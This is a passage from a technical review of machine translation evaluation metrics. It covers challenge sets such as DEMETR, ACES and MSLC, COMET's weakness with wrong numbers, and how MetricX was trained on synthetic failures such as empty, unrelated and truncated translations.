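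Real metrics behaved similarly. For BERTScore, the average ratio was 0.044 for a wrong number and 0.33 for lowercasing the sentence. COMET-QE's ratio was 0.46 to 0.72 for repeated words but only 0.16 for a wrong name or a reversed negation. No learned metric had a ratio above 0.07 for wrong numbers.

Accuracy and sensitivity can differ because accuracy counts only the direction of each score change, while the sensitivity ratio averages its size. If one kind of damage lowers every score by 0.01, accuracy is 100%, but the ratio in the example above would be just 0.017. If another lowers half of the scores by 0.30 and raises the other half by 0.01, accuracy is only 50%, but the ratio is 0.24. COMET-QE consistently gives translations a very slightly higher score when the full stop is missing, and Karpinska and colleagues describe it as insensitive to that change. Such a small difference could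 decide which of two otherwise identical translations scores higher, but hardly ever when they differ in other ways. COMET-QE was weak on both measures for unrelated sentences.

Most of the metrics do not accept an empty string, so Karpinska and colleagues used a single full stop to compute the ratio. If the metric in the example scored the full stop at 0.60, the denominator would shrink from 0.60 to 0.20 and both ratios would triple, even though the metric still scored the damaged translations the same way. Some ratios for unrelated or shuffled text reached 2.20, which means that the text lowered the score more than twice as much as a lone full stop did. The ratio is reasonably safe for comparing kinds of damage within one metric but less so for comparing two metrics, and Karpinska and colleagues call it a rough estimate.

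### ACES and pairs that differ in more than one way

Amrhein and colleagues entered ACES in the first WMT subtask for challenge sets. It has 36,476 examples of 68 phenomena in 146 language pairs. They organised it around the accuracy errors in the MQM scheme and added errors of real-world knowledge and output in the wrong language. About two thirds of the examples are mistranslations, and the only fluency errors are in punctuation.

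Many of the pairs are harder than DEMETR's because the two candidates differ in wording as well as in correctness. The tests for wrong numbers and names have three levels. In one example, the reference is "Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna were, however, influences on the album." At the first level, both candidates reword the reference slightly in the same way, but one has "Garza" in place of "Madonna". At the second, the wrong candidate copies the reference except for the name, while the correct one remains a close paraphrase. At the third, the correct candidate is worded quite differently ("The record was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though."), so a metric that relies on shared words will score the candidate with "Garza" higher.

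To make omissions, Amrhein and colleagues removed a phrase from the source sentence, translated both the full and the shortened source, and kept the pair only if deleting words from the full translation produced the shorter one. Both translations therefore tend to read naturally. They made additions by pairing the shortened source with the full translation, which contains something that source does not.

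Their measure is $\tau=(C-D)/(C+D)$, where $C$ is the number of pairs in which the correct candidate scores higher and $D$ is the number of all other pairs, including ties. The table converts $\tau$ to challenge accuracy, $(1+\tau)/2$, so a $\tau$ of 0 becomes 50%. The last column averages 24 metrics. COMET-22 is a reference-based successor to COMET.

| Error | BLEU | COMET-QE | COMET-22 | Average |
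|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content added | 87% | 23% | 67% | 65% |
| Content omitted | 72% | 70% | 90% | 86% |
| Mistranslation | 35% | 71% | 77% | 68% |
| Text left untranslated | 68% | 57% | 77% | 70% |
| Title or name wrongly translated | 80% | 56% | 95% | 87% |
| Word too specific | 8% | 81% | 85% | 66% |
| Word too general | 7% | 72% | 77% | 58% |
| Real-world knowledge | 12% | 66% | 79% | 64% |
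| Wrong language | 83% | 25% | 34% | 54% |
| Punctuation | 82% | 63% | 77% | 79% |

No metric was best in every category. Amrhein and colleagues combined the categories into one score, which runs from −29.1 to 29.1 and gives most weight to additions, omissions, mistranslations and words that are too specific or too general. KG-BERTScore, a reference-free metric, came first with 17.28, and BLEU came last with −3.13. The researchers warn against choosing a metric by this score alone, because the categories differ in difficulty. ACES also has no set of wholly unrelated sentences, so a good score on it doesn't show whether a metric avoids the failure that DEMETR revealed in COMET-QE.

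COMET-QE failed in a different way on additions, where its accuracy was 23%. In more than three quarters of the pairs, it scored the translation with unsupported content at least as high as the correct one. Training on more detailed human ratings did not reliably prevent this. Google entered two versions of an early MetricX model of the same size, one trained on DA ratings and the other on DA and MQM ratings. Adding the MQM ratings raised accuracy on words that are too general from 69% to 80%, but lowered it on additions from 70% to 36%.

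### "Undertranslation" is not omission

Both collections use "undertranslation" to mean translating a word too generally. In DEMETR, religious "ceremonies" become religious "activities". Amrhein and colleagues give the example of "car" becoming "vehicle". Both collections treat missing content separately, as omission or incompleteness, and only those results show whether metrics notice missing text. In ACES, average accuracy is 86% for omissions and 58% for words that are too general.

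The two undertranslation tests also show how much accuracy depends on how the pairs are built. Both nominally test the same error, but BLEU's accuracy was 69.5% in DEMETR and 7% in ACES. In DEMETR, the candidates differ by one word. In ACES, the wrong candidate is the reference with one noun replaced and the correct one is a paraphrase, so the wrong one nearly always shares more words with the reference. COMET-QE doesn't use the reference, and its accuracy differed much less, at 78% in DEMETR and 72% in ACES.

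Some of the automatically made examples are also doubtful. One replaces "son" with "male offspring", which is clumsy but means the same thing. A difference of a few points between two metrics in this category therefore probably means little.

### What a reference protects against, and what it hides

ACES shows that using a reference translation can make a metric less accurate, although DEMETR's results suggest that a reference is a safeguard. When the wrong candidate in a pair had nearly the same words as the reference but a different meaning (two cities swapped, for example), reference-based metrics were right only 52.5% of the time on average, against 61.5% for reference-free ones. Amrhein and colleagues also corrected real translation errors in two ways, once with the reference's own word and once with a synonym. Reference-based metrics were less likely to score the corrected translation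 above the uncorrected one when the correction used a synonym. Reference-free metrics did about equally well with either.

A reference can also be ambiguous where the source isn't. The German "Bäckerin" means a female baker, but the English reference has only "baker". One candidate translation has "female baker" and the other "male baker", so a metric must use the source to choose correctly. UniTE, which takes in both the source and the reference, was right in 97% of pairs about men in stereotypically male jobs and in 5.5% of those about women in such jobs. It chose "male" almost every time, but its average over the two groups is close to 50%, which would look like guessing. COMETKiwi, a reference-free metric, was right in 97% of the pairs about men and 98% of those about women.

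A metric that has no reference can still ignore the source. English "since" can mean either "because" or "from the time", while French and German use different words for the two. COMET-QE takes only the source and the candidate translations as input. It chose correctly in 105 of 106 pairs when the source meant "from the time" but in none of 106 when it meant "because", so the source's meaning did not determine its scores.

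Several reference-free metrics also scored an untranslated copy of the source higher than a real translation, the same failure that Kanojia and colleagues had seen in MonoTransQuest. COMETKiwi again did well, so reference-free metrics can avoid this failure.

Based on these results, Amrhein and colleagues recommended that developers combine metrics with different strengths, give more weight to the source and less to overlap with the reference, and add language-specific information instead of relying on multilingual representations. They also kept the easy tests in ACES on purpose, so that developers would notice if a new metric lost an ability that older ones had.

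A single score does not tell a user whether a metric found the error or marked the sentence down for something else. Moghe, Fazla and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets*, addressed this with SPAN-ACES, a version of ACES that records where the error lies in each wrong candidate. They tested metrics that mark errors as well as scoring, and compared the marked words with the recorded ones. The best result was an F1 of 26.9 out of 100, so a metric may prefer the right candidate without being able to locate what is wrong with the other. Moghe and colleagues also ran the original scoring test on 50 metrics from WMT's 2022 and 2023 tasks and still found that most of them largely ignored the source. (The general-purpose language models they tried did worse than word counting, but those were models of 2023 or earlier.)

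### Letting COMET choose among 100 candidates

Anyone who writes a challenge set has to guess in advance what a metric will miss. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) reduced this guessing in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They had a translation model produce 100 translations of each sentence, used COMET to choose one, and looked at what was wrong with the translations it chose.

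The method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, needs no human reference, because each candidate takes its turn as a reference for the others. If $x$ is the source and $h_1,\dots,h_{100}$ are the candidates, the winner is the $h_i$ with the highest average

$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100}S(x,h_i,h_j).$$

The idea is that a good translation should resemble most of the other candidates. Random sampling also produces many flawed candidates, so if a metric doesn't detect some error, translations with that error have a good chance of being chosen.

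Amrhein and Sennrich noticed wrong numbers and names in the winning translations. In one example, COMET chose a translation with 1980 as the year a musician called Green left a band, but the year in the source was 1970. Most candidates in cases like this had the right number. In another example, the Algerian president's name changed from Tebboune to Tebboene. To measure the problem, they compared the numbers in each chosen translation with those in the source, and the personal names with those in the reference. The table gives F1 scores for about 1,000 sentences in each translation direction. Beam search, the usual way of producing a translation, looks for the text with the highest probability under the translation model and uses no metric.

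| Method of choosing | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| chrF++ (letter and word overlap) | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| COMET trained on DA | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| COMET trained on MQM | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |
| COMET retrained on synthetic errors | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

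The automatic count includes false alarms, such as "3 pm" becoming "15:00", so Amrhein and Sennrich checked all the number mismatches by hand. Genuine errors affected 4.4% of numbers when BLEU was used to choose the translation, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the DA version of COMET and 16.6% with the MQM version.

Part of this comes from the method, since COMET wasn't designed to compare one flawed candidate with another. When Amrhein and Sennrich used it to choose the candidate closest to real human references, the MQM version's F1 for numbers rose from 82.4 to 91.4 in German–English and from 77.1 to 86.0 in English–German. The DA version hardly changed, so bad references are a less likely explanation for its weakness with numbers.

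They then damaged good translations and measured the drop in the DA version's score. Changing a number lowered the score by 0.037 on average, changing a name by 0.068 and changing a random noun by 0.232. Replacing one professional translation with another moved the score up or down by 0.111 on average, about three times as much as a wrong number. A metric can therefore look safe when tested on minimal pairs. COMET usually scores a translation with a wrong number slightly lower when everything else is equal, but real candidates also differ in wording, and harmless differences will often outweigh the error.

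Fluency may explain part of the gap between numbers and nouns. Changing a letter in a noun usually produces a misspelling, while changing a digit produces another valid number.

### Retraining on wrong numbers and names

The obvious explanation is that wrong numbers are rare in the rated translations used to train COMET. Amrhein and Sennrich tested this by adding synthetic examples to the training data. They took existing German–English and English–German outputs that contained a number or a name, damaged that number or name, and gave the result the original human rating minus a penalty. They added about 61,000 of these examples to some 640,000 real ones and trained three models, with penalties of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations.

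The table shows how much each kind of damage lowers the score, averaged over both translation directions.

| Damage | Original COMET | Penalty 0.2 | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number changed | 0.037 | 0.047 | 0.219 | 0.393 |
| Name changed | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.198 | 0.343 |
| Random noun changed | 0.232 | 0.219 | 0.279 | 0.337 |
| Source copied untranslated | 1.02 | 1.15 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
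| Unrelated sentence | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.36 |

With the largest penalty, a wrong number lowered the score ten times as much as before, while system-level agreement with human raters stayed practically the same.

Retraining also fixed the problem only partly. The retrained model still lowered a translation's score less for a replaced digit than for a replaced letter in a noun. When choosing among 100 candidate translations, it made fewer errors than the original model, but in English–German both overlap metrics still did better on numbers and names. In German–English, it beat one of the two overlap metrics on numbers and one on names.

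Retraining also helped only partly with kinds of damage missing from the new training data. Amrhein and Sennrich had retrained the model on misspelt names but not on names replaced by other names. In German–English, the penalty for adding a letter to a name rose from 0.054 to 0.412, while the penalty for using a completely different name rose from 0.122 to 0.267. The retrained model therefore penalised a misspelt name more than a wrong one, reversing the original model's ranking.

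As a side effect, the score drop for copying the source untranslated was more than 40% smaller in the model with the largest penalty than in the original model, perhaps because a copy has all the right numbers and names. The drop for an unrelated sentence barely changed, so this is not just a change of scale. The evidence comes from one training run per penalty, but the drop for copying shrinks steadily from the smallest penalty to the largest.

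Amrhein and Sennrich tried larger shares of synthetic data, up to 100%, but sensitivity to numbers and names, relative to nouns, improved most at about 10%. Above that, the model has fewer undamaged examples to contrast with the damaged ones. They suspect, but did not test, that the remaining weakness comes from XLM-RoBERTa, the language model COMET is built on, which may represent different numbers too similarly for later training to separate them easily.

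## 2023 to 2024: training a metric on constructed failures

Amrhein and Sennrich had put wrong numbers and names into COMET's training data. A team at Google did something similar for cruder failures in MetricX, its family of learned metrics. The team began in 2023 with candidates that copy the reference word for word. BLEU always gives such a copy the top score, but MetricX often scored it below a machine translation.

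### A perfect match that scored badly

*MetricX-23* (Juraska, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2023) builds its metric on mT5, a multilingual language model whose largest version has 13 billion parameters. The metric takes the candidate and the reference together as one input text, whereas COMET turns each into numbers separately before comparing them. To generate text, mT5 assigns a number to every item in its vocabulary at each step. Juraska and colleagues picked one item arbitrarily and trained the network so that this item's number at the first step matched the human rating. A separate reference-free version takes the source as input instead of the reference.

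Training had two stages, the first on DA ratings of about a million translations and the second on about 114,000 MQM ratings, which covered only three language pairs. Some DA raters are stricter than others, so the first stage used z-scores, which give the number of standard deviations above or below a rater's average. The z-scores ranged from about −17 to 5, and squared error gives extreme values a lot of weight, so Juraska and colleagues clipped them to between −1 and 1. After clipping, an unrelated sentence and a merely poor translation can both end up at −1, and only the second stage can teach the model how much worse the unrelated sentence is.

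One of DEMETR's baselines checks that the reference, entered as a candidate, scores higher than the machine translation. MetricX passed in 31% of pairs after training on DA ratings alone, and typically in 80% to 90% after training on MQM ratings alone. After training on both in two stages, it passed in only 46%, although it agreed better with human raters on individual segments than after training on either kind alone. A likely reason is that most rated candidates are machine translations, so the model rarely sees a candidate identical to the reference in training and doesn't learn that such a candidate is perfect.

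Juraska and colleagues supplied the missing examples. They copied more than 180,000 references into the candidate's place and labelled each copy with the best possible score. They also made an equal number of examples with an empty candidate and the worst possible score. They then mixed a sample of both into the ratings, about 1% in the first stage and 2% in the second. The table gives the results of adding these examples in one stage, both or neither. Agreement is the percentage of pairs of translations that the metric and the raters order the same way, counting ties.

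| Stage with synthetic examples | Reference scores higher | Agreement, English–German | Agreement, Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46.20% | 61.50 | 54.09 |
| First only | 82.03% | 61.46 | 53.70 |
| Second only | 91.93% | 61.61 | 54.05 |
| Both | 97.53% | 61.35 | 53.61 |

The pass rate doubled, while agreement barely changed. Each row averages three training runs of a 3.7-billion-parameter model. Runs of the same recipe had standard deviations of 0.12 for English–German and 0.29 for Chinese–English, so most of the differences in the last two columns could be noise. Google entered a model that used synthetic examples only in the second stage, because the team didn't try using them in both stages until after the deadline.

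When Juraska and colleagues trained on DA ratings alone, segment-level agreement slowly fell as the share of synthetic examples rose. With MQM ratings alone, the synthetic examples raised agreement slightly. The team used DEMETR only for the reference check, so these results do not show whether the model learned anything from the empty candidates.

### Two models called MetricX-23

The public version of MetricX-23 differs from the one Google entered at WMT. Its model card, Google's *MetricX-23*, describes a much wider range of synthetic examples. Besides copies of the reference, these include shortened and duplicated translations, unrelated sentences, gibberish and translations missing their final punctuation. One set replaces the final punctuation mark in Chinese, Japanese, Hindi or Bengali with its Latin equivalent. The public model also gives a penalty on the MQM scale from 0 to 25.

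In later comparisons, a result for "MetricX-23" on duplicated text could come from a model that had seen such text in training or from one that had not.

Google drew most of these sets from DA data in about 43 language pairs, with 500 examples for each target language. Each set made up between 0.1% and 1% of the training data in the first stage and around 0.05% in the second. DEMETR no longer covered everything the developers wanted to measure, so they built a new test set with the same methods as the training examples and used it to choose these proportions. The model card includes figures for agreement with raters but not for the new test set.

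Google gave every shortened translation the worst possible score, whether it had lost a few words or most of the text. This label is hard to defend, because a translation missing only its last phrase is bad but still more useful than gibberish. The developers changed the label the following year.

### Seven recipes for MetricX-24

Juraska and colleagues trained MetricX-24, a hybrid metric, on a mixture of examples, some with only the source, some with only the reference and some with both. A user can therefore leave out the reference and use the same model as a reference-free metric. The team used seven methods to create synthetic examples.

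| Category | Candidate | Assigned penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Nothing | 25 |
| Gibberish | Random words from the vocabulary of all the references, similar in length to the reference | 25 |
| Unrelated | The reference for some other source, similar in length | 25 |
| Undertranslation | A translation without one of its sentences or, if it has only one, without some words at the end | 5 to 25 |
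| Duplication | A translation written twice, with a space between | 25 |
| Missing punctuation | The reference without its final punctuation mark | 1 |
| Reference-matching | An exact copy of the reference | 0 |

No person rated these examples, so the labels are correct only if the assumptions behind them hold. That is a safe assumption for an empty, random or unrelated candidate, which deserves the penalty of 25 however good the original translation was. The labels for missing punctuation and reference-matching assume that the reference is perfect, which it often isn't.

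The unrelated candidates are a demanding test of fluency bias because they are human translations, which will often read better than the machine translations they are compared with. A grader that relied on fluency would rank most of these pairs incorrectly.

The seven recipes cover gross failures, one trivial error and one kind of perfect translation. None of them changes a number, swaps a name or deletes a "not", the errors that Amrhein and Sennrich, Karpinska and colleagues, and Kanojia and colleagues had found metrics penalising too little.

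Juraska and colleagues trained MetricX-24, like its predecessor, first on DA ratings and then on MQM ratings. They added one synthetic example for every 100 rated ones in the first stage, and one per category for every 5,000 rated ones in the second. They used the duplication examples only for testing, which left six categories for training, so about one example in 830 was synthetic in the second stage.

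Even so few examples can affect training, because squared error gives large misses much more weight. If the model gives an unrelated sentence a penalty of 1 when the label is 25, the squared error is 576. If it misses a typical rated translation by 2 points, the squared error is 4, so the unrelated sentence counts as much as 144 ordinary translations. At one in 5,000, such sentences would add only about 0.12 to an average loss of about 4. This is small enough to leave ordinary scoring mostly unchanged, and the model can remove the added loss without losing accuracy elsewhere, since no rated example gives unrelated text a good score.

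The second stage of MetricX-24's training also included a small share of DA ratings. Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, the report on that year's WMT metrics task, say the DA ratings were included to preserve performance on language pairs without MQM ratings. A model that finishes its training on a few language pairs may get worse at the others. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, measured the effect in the next version, which kept the synthetic examples in both stages. Adding DA ratings to the second stage raised average system-level agreement on nine language pairs with ESA ratings from 85.7 to 87.1, but segment-level agreement only from 55.0 to 55.1. They mixed DA and MQM ratings in equal parts, so the gain in MetricX-24 may have been different.

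### The same model with and without synthetic examples

Juraska and colleagues trained the hybrid model with and without the synthetic examples to isolate their effect. The table shows challenge accuracy when the model had a reference. The last column gives the share of the original failures that disappeared.

| Damage | Without synthetic examples | With synthetic examples | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
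| Empty | 51.43% | 94.14% | 88% |
| Unrelated | 81.00% | 99.14% | 95% |
| Undertranslation | 68.75% | 96.25% | 88% |
| Duplication | 87.57% | 94.43% | 55% |
| Missing punctuation | 83.66% | 84.97% | 8% |

Without synthetic examples, the model did no better than chance at telling a translation from an empty string. Karpinska and colleagues' sensitivity ratio, which divides each score drop by the drop for an empty string, can therefore be unreliable for a metric like this one. The denominator would often be close to zero or negative.

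The result for unrelated sentences is more surprising, because the model had a reference to compare them with. It missed 19% of them before training on synthetic examples and fewer than 1% afterward. A reference alone therefore does not guarantee that a learned metric will notice text on another subject. COMET, also given a reference, caught every unrelated sentence in DEMETR, but those pairs may have been easier, because DEMETR contains only translations into English that people had checked.

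Detection of undertranslation improved almost as much, but the model could have learned to penalise abrupt endings without checking whether the source contains more. A sentence that has lost its last few words often stops abruptly and has no full stop. The missing-punctuation examples may have discouraged the model from heavily penalising a missing full stop alone, because they are complete sentences without one and have a penalty of only 1. Deleting a whole sentence from a longer translation is a better test, since the remaining text can still read well. The omissions in ACES, which Amrhein and colleagues made by translating a shortened source, are an even better test.

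Duplication is the only category in the table that tests transfer. The model had no training examples of duplicated text, yet its failures fell by more than half. Training on empty and shortened candidates may have led it to compare the amount of text on each side, which would also help it detect a candidate twice as long as it should be. But the gain is only 7 points, and there was one training run per setting. Among models with MQM ratings and no synthetic examples, MetricX-23's pass rate on the reference check varied between about 80% and 90%, so small differences in training could account for the 7 points. The gains of 18 to 43 points in the first three rows are much harder to explain that way.

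Juraska and colleagues also ran MetricX-23 on these tests, presumably in the version they had entered at WMT. It scored 38.14% on duplication and 57.75% on undertranslation. The finished MetricX-24 scored 56 points higher on duplication, but in the controlled comparison, synthetic examples account for only 7 of those points. MetricX-24 gained the other 49 without synthetic examples, so they must come from something else that changed between the versions, such as the new hybrid input or the additional ratings. For undertranslation, synthetic examples account for about 27 of the 38 points gained. A developer who adds synthetic examples and releases a new model at the same time can easily overestimate how much the examples helped.

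### What agreement with raters showed

On English–German, the synthetic examples raised segment-level agreement with human raters from 61.17 to 61.75. This gain of 0.58 may be slightly more than chance, since three runs of the MetricX-23 recipe at the same model size had a standard deviation of 0.19 on an earlier English–German test. But it is tiny compared with the gain of about 2 points from increasing MetricX-23 from 1.2 to 3.7 billion parameters.

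A developer who looked only at agreement would see a slightly better metric and could easily drop the synthetic examples as not worth the trouble. They would miss that the metric had previously scored empty strings above translations half the time and no longer did.

WMT's official 2024 comparison could not show the repair either. MetricX-24 finished in the top group of three metrics, but Freitag and colleagues had excluded the worst translation system as an outlier. Its average English–German penalty was 13.46, compared with 5.07 for the next worst. They had good statistical reason to exclude it, since one terrible system can inflate every metric's correlation. But it was also the system most likely to produce the kinds of output that the synthetic examples were for.

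The candidate-only sentinel again did well at the segment level. For English–German, its agreement was 0.517, compared with 0.526 for MetricX-24 without a reference.

### Why the missing full stop stayed a problem

Punctuation accuracy rose by only 1.3 points, which Juraska and colleagues attribute to imperfect references. They removed the final punctuation mark from a reference and labelled the result 1, which assumes the reference had no other errors. If it did, the label made the result look better than it was.

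The WMT 2024 human ratings suggest that this was common. On news texts, annotators gave the two human English–German translations average penalties of 1.38 and 1.84. A label of 1 for a human translation missing its full stop is therefore a smaller penalty than such translations received on average with the full stop in place.

If one reference is flawless and another has a major error, losing a full stop should change their penalties from 0 to 0.1 and from 5 to 5.1 under the usual MQM weights. The recipe labels both 1, which is 0.9 too harsh for the first and 4.1 too lenient for the second. These labelling errors are many times larger than the effect the model is supposed to learn. Uncertainty about the reference's quality hardly matters for an unrelated sentence, because its penalty stays close to 25 whatever the original translation was like.

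Amrhein and Sennrich's labels avoid this problem, because each is a real human rating minus a fixed penalty. It would be easy to test this method on punctuation by giving the model the same sentence with and without its full stop, with labels that differ by exactly the intended penalty. The method would not work for every small error, though, because a fixed penalty is appropriate only if the damage is always equally serious. *HydraQE* (2026), a paper on a metric for speech translation, notes that changing one or two words may alter the meaning drastically or hardly at all. Its developers borrowed the MetricX approach but concentrated on very bad translations, partly for that reason.

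The loss function suggests another explanation, which Juraska and colleagues did not test. If the model gives an unpunctuated reference a penalty of 0 when the label is 1, the squared error is 1, compared with 576 for the unrelated sentence in the earlier example. Both categories appear once per 5,000 rated examples in the second stage, so learning about punctuation would reduce the total loss very little. Better labels might not help unless the developers also used more unpunctuated examples.

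Another possibility is that accuracy did improve but the test was too small to show it. The published punctuation percentages all correspond to whole numbers of items out of 153, which suggests a test of that size. The other percentages in the table fit tests of 700 items, or 400 for undertranslation. If the punctuation test had 153 items, the model got 128 right without synthetic examples and 130 with them. The 95% margin of error for the second score alone is about 6 percentage points either way.

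Both models scored the same items, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a difference of two items is too small to show whether the synthetic examples helped. Even if they fixed two items and broke none, two chance changes would go in the same direction half the time. The data are compatible with a real gain of several points, no effect, or a small loss.

Without a reference, punctuation accuracy fell from 77.78% to 69.28%, which would be a drop from 119 to 106 items out of 153. This drop of 13 items is harder to attribute to chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation if the two models disagreed on fewer than about 40 items, but the percentages alone do not show how many they disagreed on.

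The labels could have caused such a drop. When Google trained the reference-free versions of MetricX-23, it left out the reference-matching examples, because without a reference there is nothing to match. If the team did the same for the source-only examples in MetricX-24, the training data included human translations missing a full stop, labelled 1, but no intact copies labelled 0. Ordinary machine translations are usually rated worse than 1. In WMT's 2024 English–German data, the systems kept in the calculation averaged between 1.58 and 5.07. So the model could have learned that a missing full stop indicates a good translation.

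A missing full stop does little harm, but the result is a warning about other small errors with serious consequences, such as a wrong digit. Damaging the text is easy, but the developer also has to know what score it then deserves.

### Tests from the same recipes

Juraska and colleagues made the test items with the same recipes as the training items, so the large gains in the ablation show that the model learned to recognise errors made with those recipes. High accuracy on shortened translations shows that it can spot translations shortened in that particular way, but not how it would score the output of a translation system that skips a clause in the middle of a long sentence. Duplication is the partial exception, with the caveats above.

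A challenge set from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence provides an outside check on other errors. In *Machine Translation Metrics are better in evaluating Linguistic Errors on LLMs*, Avramidis, Manakhimova and colleagues (2024) started from source sentences that each test one linguistic difficulty. They collected the output of real translation systems over several years, used rules and linguists' annotations to decide which translations were correct, and paired correct translations with incorrect ones. MetricX-24 did best overall. The hybrid model averaged 81.0% across the English–German categories, and a version trained without the hybrid input led for English–Russian with 82.5%.

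The hybrid model was the best metric overall, but on English–German punctuation, which in this set means quotation marks, it scored 62.2%, slightly below the average of 64.2% for all metrics. The best score, 80.1%, came from the candidate-only sentinel, which never sees the source. This result is only loosely connected with the failed repair, because quotation marks are a different problem from full stops and the hybrid model was above average on English–Russian punctuation.

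Place names show a larger gap. With a reference, the hybrid model chose correctly in 85% of English–German cases. Without one, the same network chose correctly in 34%, so it usually scored the wrong translation at least as high. Juraska and colleagues' synthetic examples contain no wrong names. Accuracy on negation was also uneven, at 92.9% for English–German and 58.7% for English–Russian with a reference. Avramidis and colleagues built many pairs from the same source sentences, so a few awkward sentences can strongly affect the result for a single category. Even so, these are serious errors, and training on gross failures did not enable the model to catch them reliably.

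Developers can also use constructed examples to correct scores that are too harsh. For the public release of *MetricX-24 (XXL)*, Google added perfect translations, each several sentences long and generated from MQM data, to reduce a bias against long translations whose source or reference is also long. Perrella and colleagues had found signs of a similar bias in XCOMET. Compared with the WMT version, the public model's segment-level agreement rose from 0.532 to 0.543 for English–German and barely changed for the other two language pairs. System-level agreement fell slightly for all three. These figures don't establish whether the length bias shrank, because agreement with raters is a poor measure of whether a specific bias was fixed.

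Other developers have adopted the method. Freitag and colleagues note that XCOMET's training data included synthetic examples that imitate hallucinations, where a translation contains content with no basis in the source. *HydraQE* replaces good translations of speech with random segments of similar length and gives the same reason as Google, that metrics struggle with fluent but unrelated text.

They also machine-translated thousands of English sentences and labeled the translations with scores from MetricX-24 and XCOMET, using real references to make the scores more accurate. This is a cheap source of training data where human ratings are scarce, but an error that both metrics miss will enter the next metric's training data with a good score.

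## 2023 to 2026: do results on constructed errors hold for real ones?

A script that cuts off the end of a sentence or pastes in a different one makes cleaner and cruder errors than most translation systems do. A grader that does well on a test built with the same recipes as its training data, as MetricX-24 did, may therefore be no better at catching other errors. A bad result can also be uninformative if real systems never make the kind of error tested. If they make it once in a thousand sentences, critics can reasonably say that developers should work on the subtle mistranslations that users see every day.

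Summarization researchers had evidence for this objection by 2021. Human labels were scarce, so developers often trained factuality checkers, models that decide whether a summary is faithful to its article, on correct sentences that a program had damaged, for example by swapping a name or a number. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, compared these errors with ones people had marked in real summaries. The simple synthetic errors did not resemble the mistakes in XSum, a dataset of one-sentence news summaries that heavily rephrase their articles. Checkers also learned more from detailed human labels than from synthetic errors.

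This is good evidence that swapped names are a poor stand-in for factual errors in general. It applies less to empty, unrelated or half-finished output, because those failures look much the same whether a script or a translation system produces them.

Such failures do occur. A system in WMT's 2023 task returned empty strings for some inputs. Lavie and colleagues report that annotators in the 2025 task marked many English–Arabic segments as wrong from beginning to end because the translation was in the wrong dialect. Incomplete output is more common. *Hy-MT3* reports omissions or additions in 21.2% of 5,000 translations of real-world text by Tencent's previous model. A language-model judge identified these errors, so the figure is approximate, and it includes small omissions as well as serious ones.

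Even rare errors matter when a grader chooses among many candidates. If each of 100 candidates has a 1% chance of being unrelated to the source, 63% of such sets contain at least one unrelated text, and a grader that scores fluent nonsense highly may choose it. An easy test is therefore still useful as a minimum requirement, because a grader that fails it is unsafe wherever quality varies, even though passing it proves little.

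### Translation systems that have barely learned to translate

The Metric Score Landscape Challenge (MSLC), from the National Research Council Canada, uses bad output from ordinary translation models instead of text damaged by a script. Its creators save copies of the models during training. Later copies translate better, so a grader's scores should rise from each copy to the next. They confirm this order with BLEU and by reading a sample of the translations.

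The challenge ran from 2023 to 2025. *MSLC24* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2024) tested English–German, English–Spanish and Japanese–Chinese. For English–German, two variants of PRISM scored the worst system above some of the better ones, although PRISM had done extremely well on the constructed errors in DEMETR. The variants may differ from the model tested there, but the objection predicts this contrast.

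The likely reason is repetition, which probably also explains why UvA-MT rated near-nonsense so highly in 2025. Both metrics score by probability, and models tend to assign very high probability to repeated text. DEMETR tests repetition only by repeating the last word, at most a few times, which is far less repetition than an immature system produces when it gets stuck in a loop.

The other two metrics that had trouble with the worst systems in 2025 were COMETKiwi and MetricX-25. MetricX-25's trouble is more surprising because Juraska and colleagues had built it on Gemma 3, a Google language model with 12 billion parameters, and had kept the synthetic failures in its training data. The trouble also arose on Japanese–Chinese, where the new metric had improved most on the usual measure, segment-level agreement with human raters. On WMT's 2024 data, that agreement rose from 53.9 to 57.7, compared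 with a rise from 53.2 to 55.5 for English–German. So neither training on constructed failures nor better agreement with raters guaranteed a sensible ranking of bad systems.

Nobody has tested why. The gibberish in MetricX's training data consists of random words, while a half-trained system tends to repeat itself or get fragments right. Most of the synthetic examples are also single sentences, whereas metrics in the 2025 challenge had to score whole documents.

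The evidence is limited because the 2025 test used one language pair and six systems, without human ratings. Half-trained systems are also somewhat artificial, since nobody releases them. But they do resemble the early models a developer builds for a language with little training data, and that developer needs to know whether each new version is better than the last. Even a grader that ranks systems correctly may be of little help if the scores barely differ. In 2024, XCOMET and a judge called GEMBA-ESA gave nearly identical scores to all the low-quality systems.

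Knowles and colleagues ask developers to run such tests before releasing a metric or, if they can't, to state that they have not tested it on low- or medium-quality translations.

### Empty output and the wrong language

MSLC also includes small sets of extreme cases. In 2024, the sets for translation from English had ten punctuation marks, ten words, ten phrases and ten longer segments per language pair. The researchers paired each source and reference with an empty translation. They also used each text as a translation with an empty source and reference.

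MetricX-24 gave empty translations medium to high scores. This can be consistent with the previous section, where synthetic training raised its accuracy on empty strings to 94%, because challenge accuracy requires only that the empty string score worse than a particular good translation. If the good translation gets a penalty of 2 and the empty string gets 10, the metric passes, but it would still score the empty string better than any real translation with a penalty above 10. The test items also differ, since MSLC includes single words and punctuation marks and MetricX-24's own test does not.

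MetricX-24 did worse in the reverse case, where the source and reference were empty but the translation was not. It scored some of the invented text higher than any of the real news translations. Most of this text was single punctuation marks, which are minor errors, but some was words and phrases.

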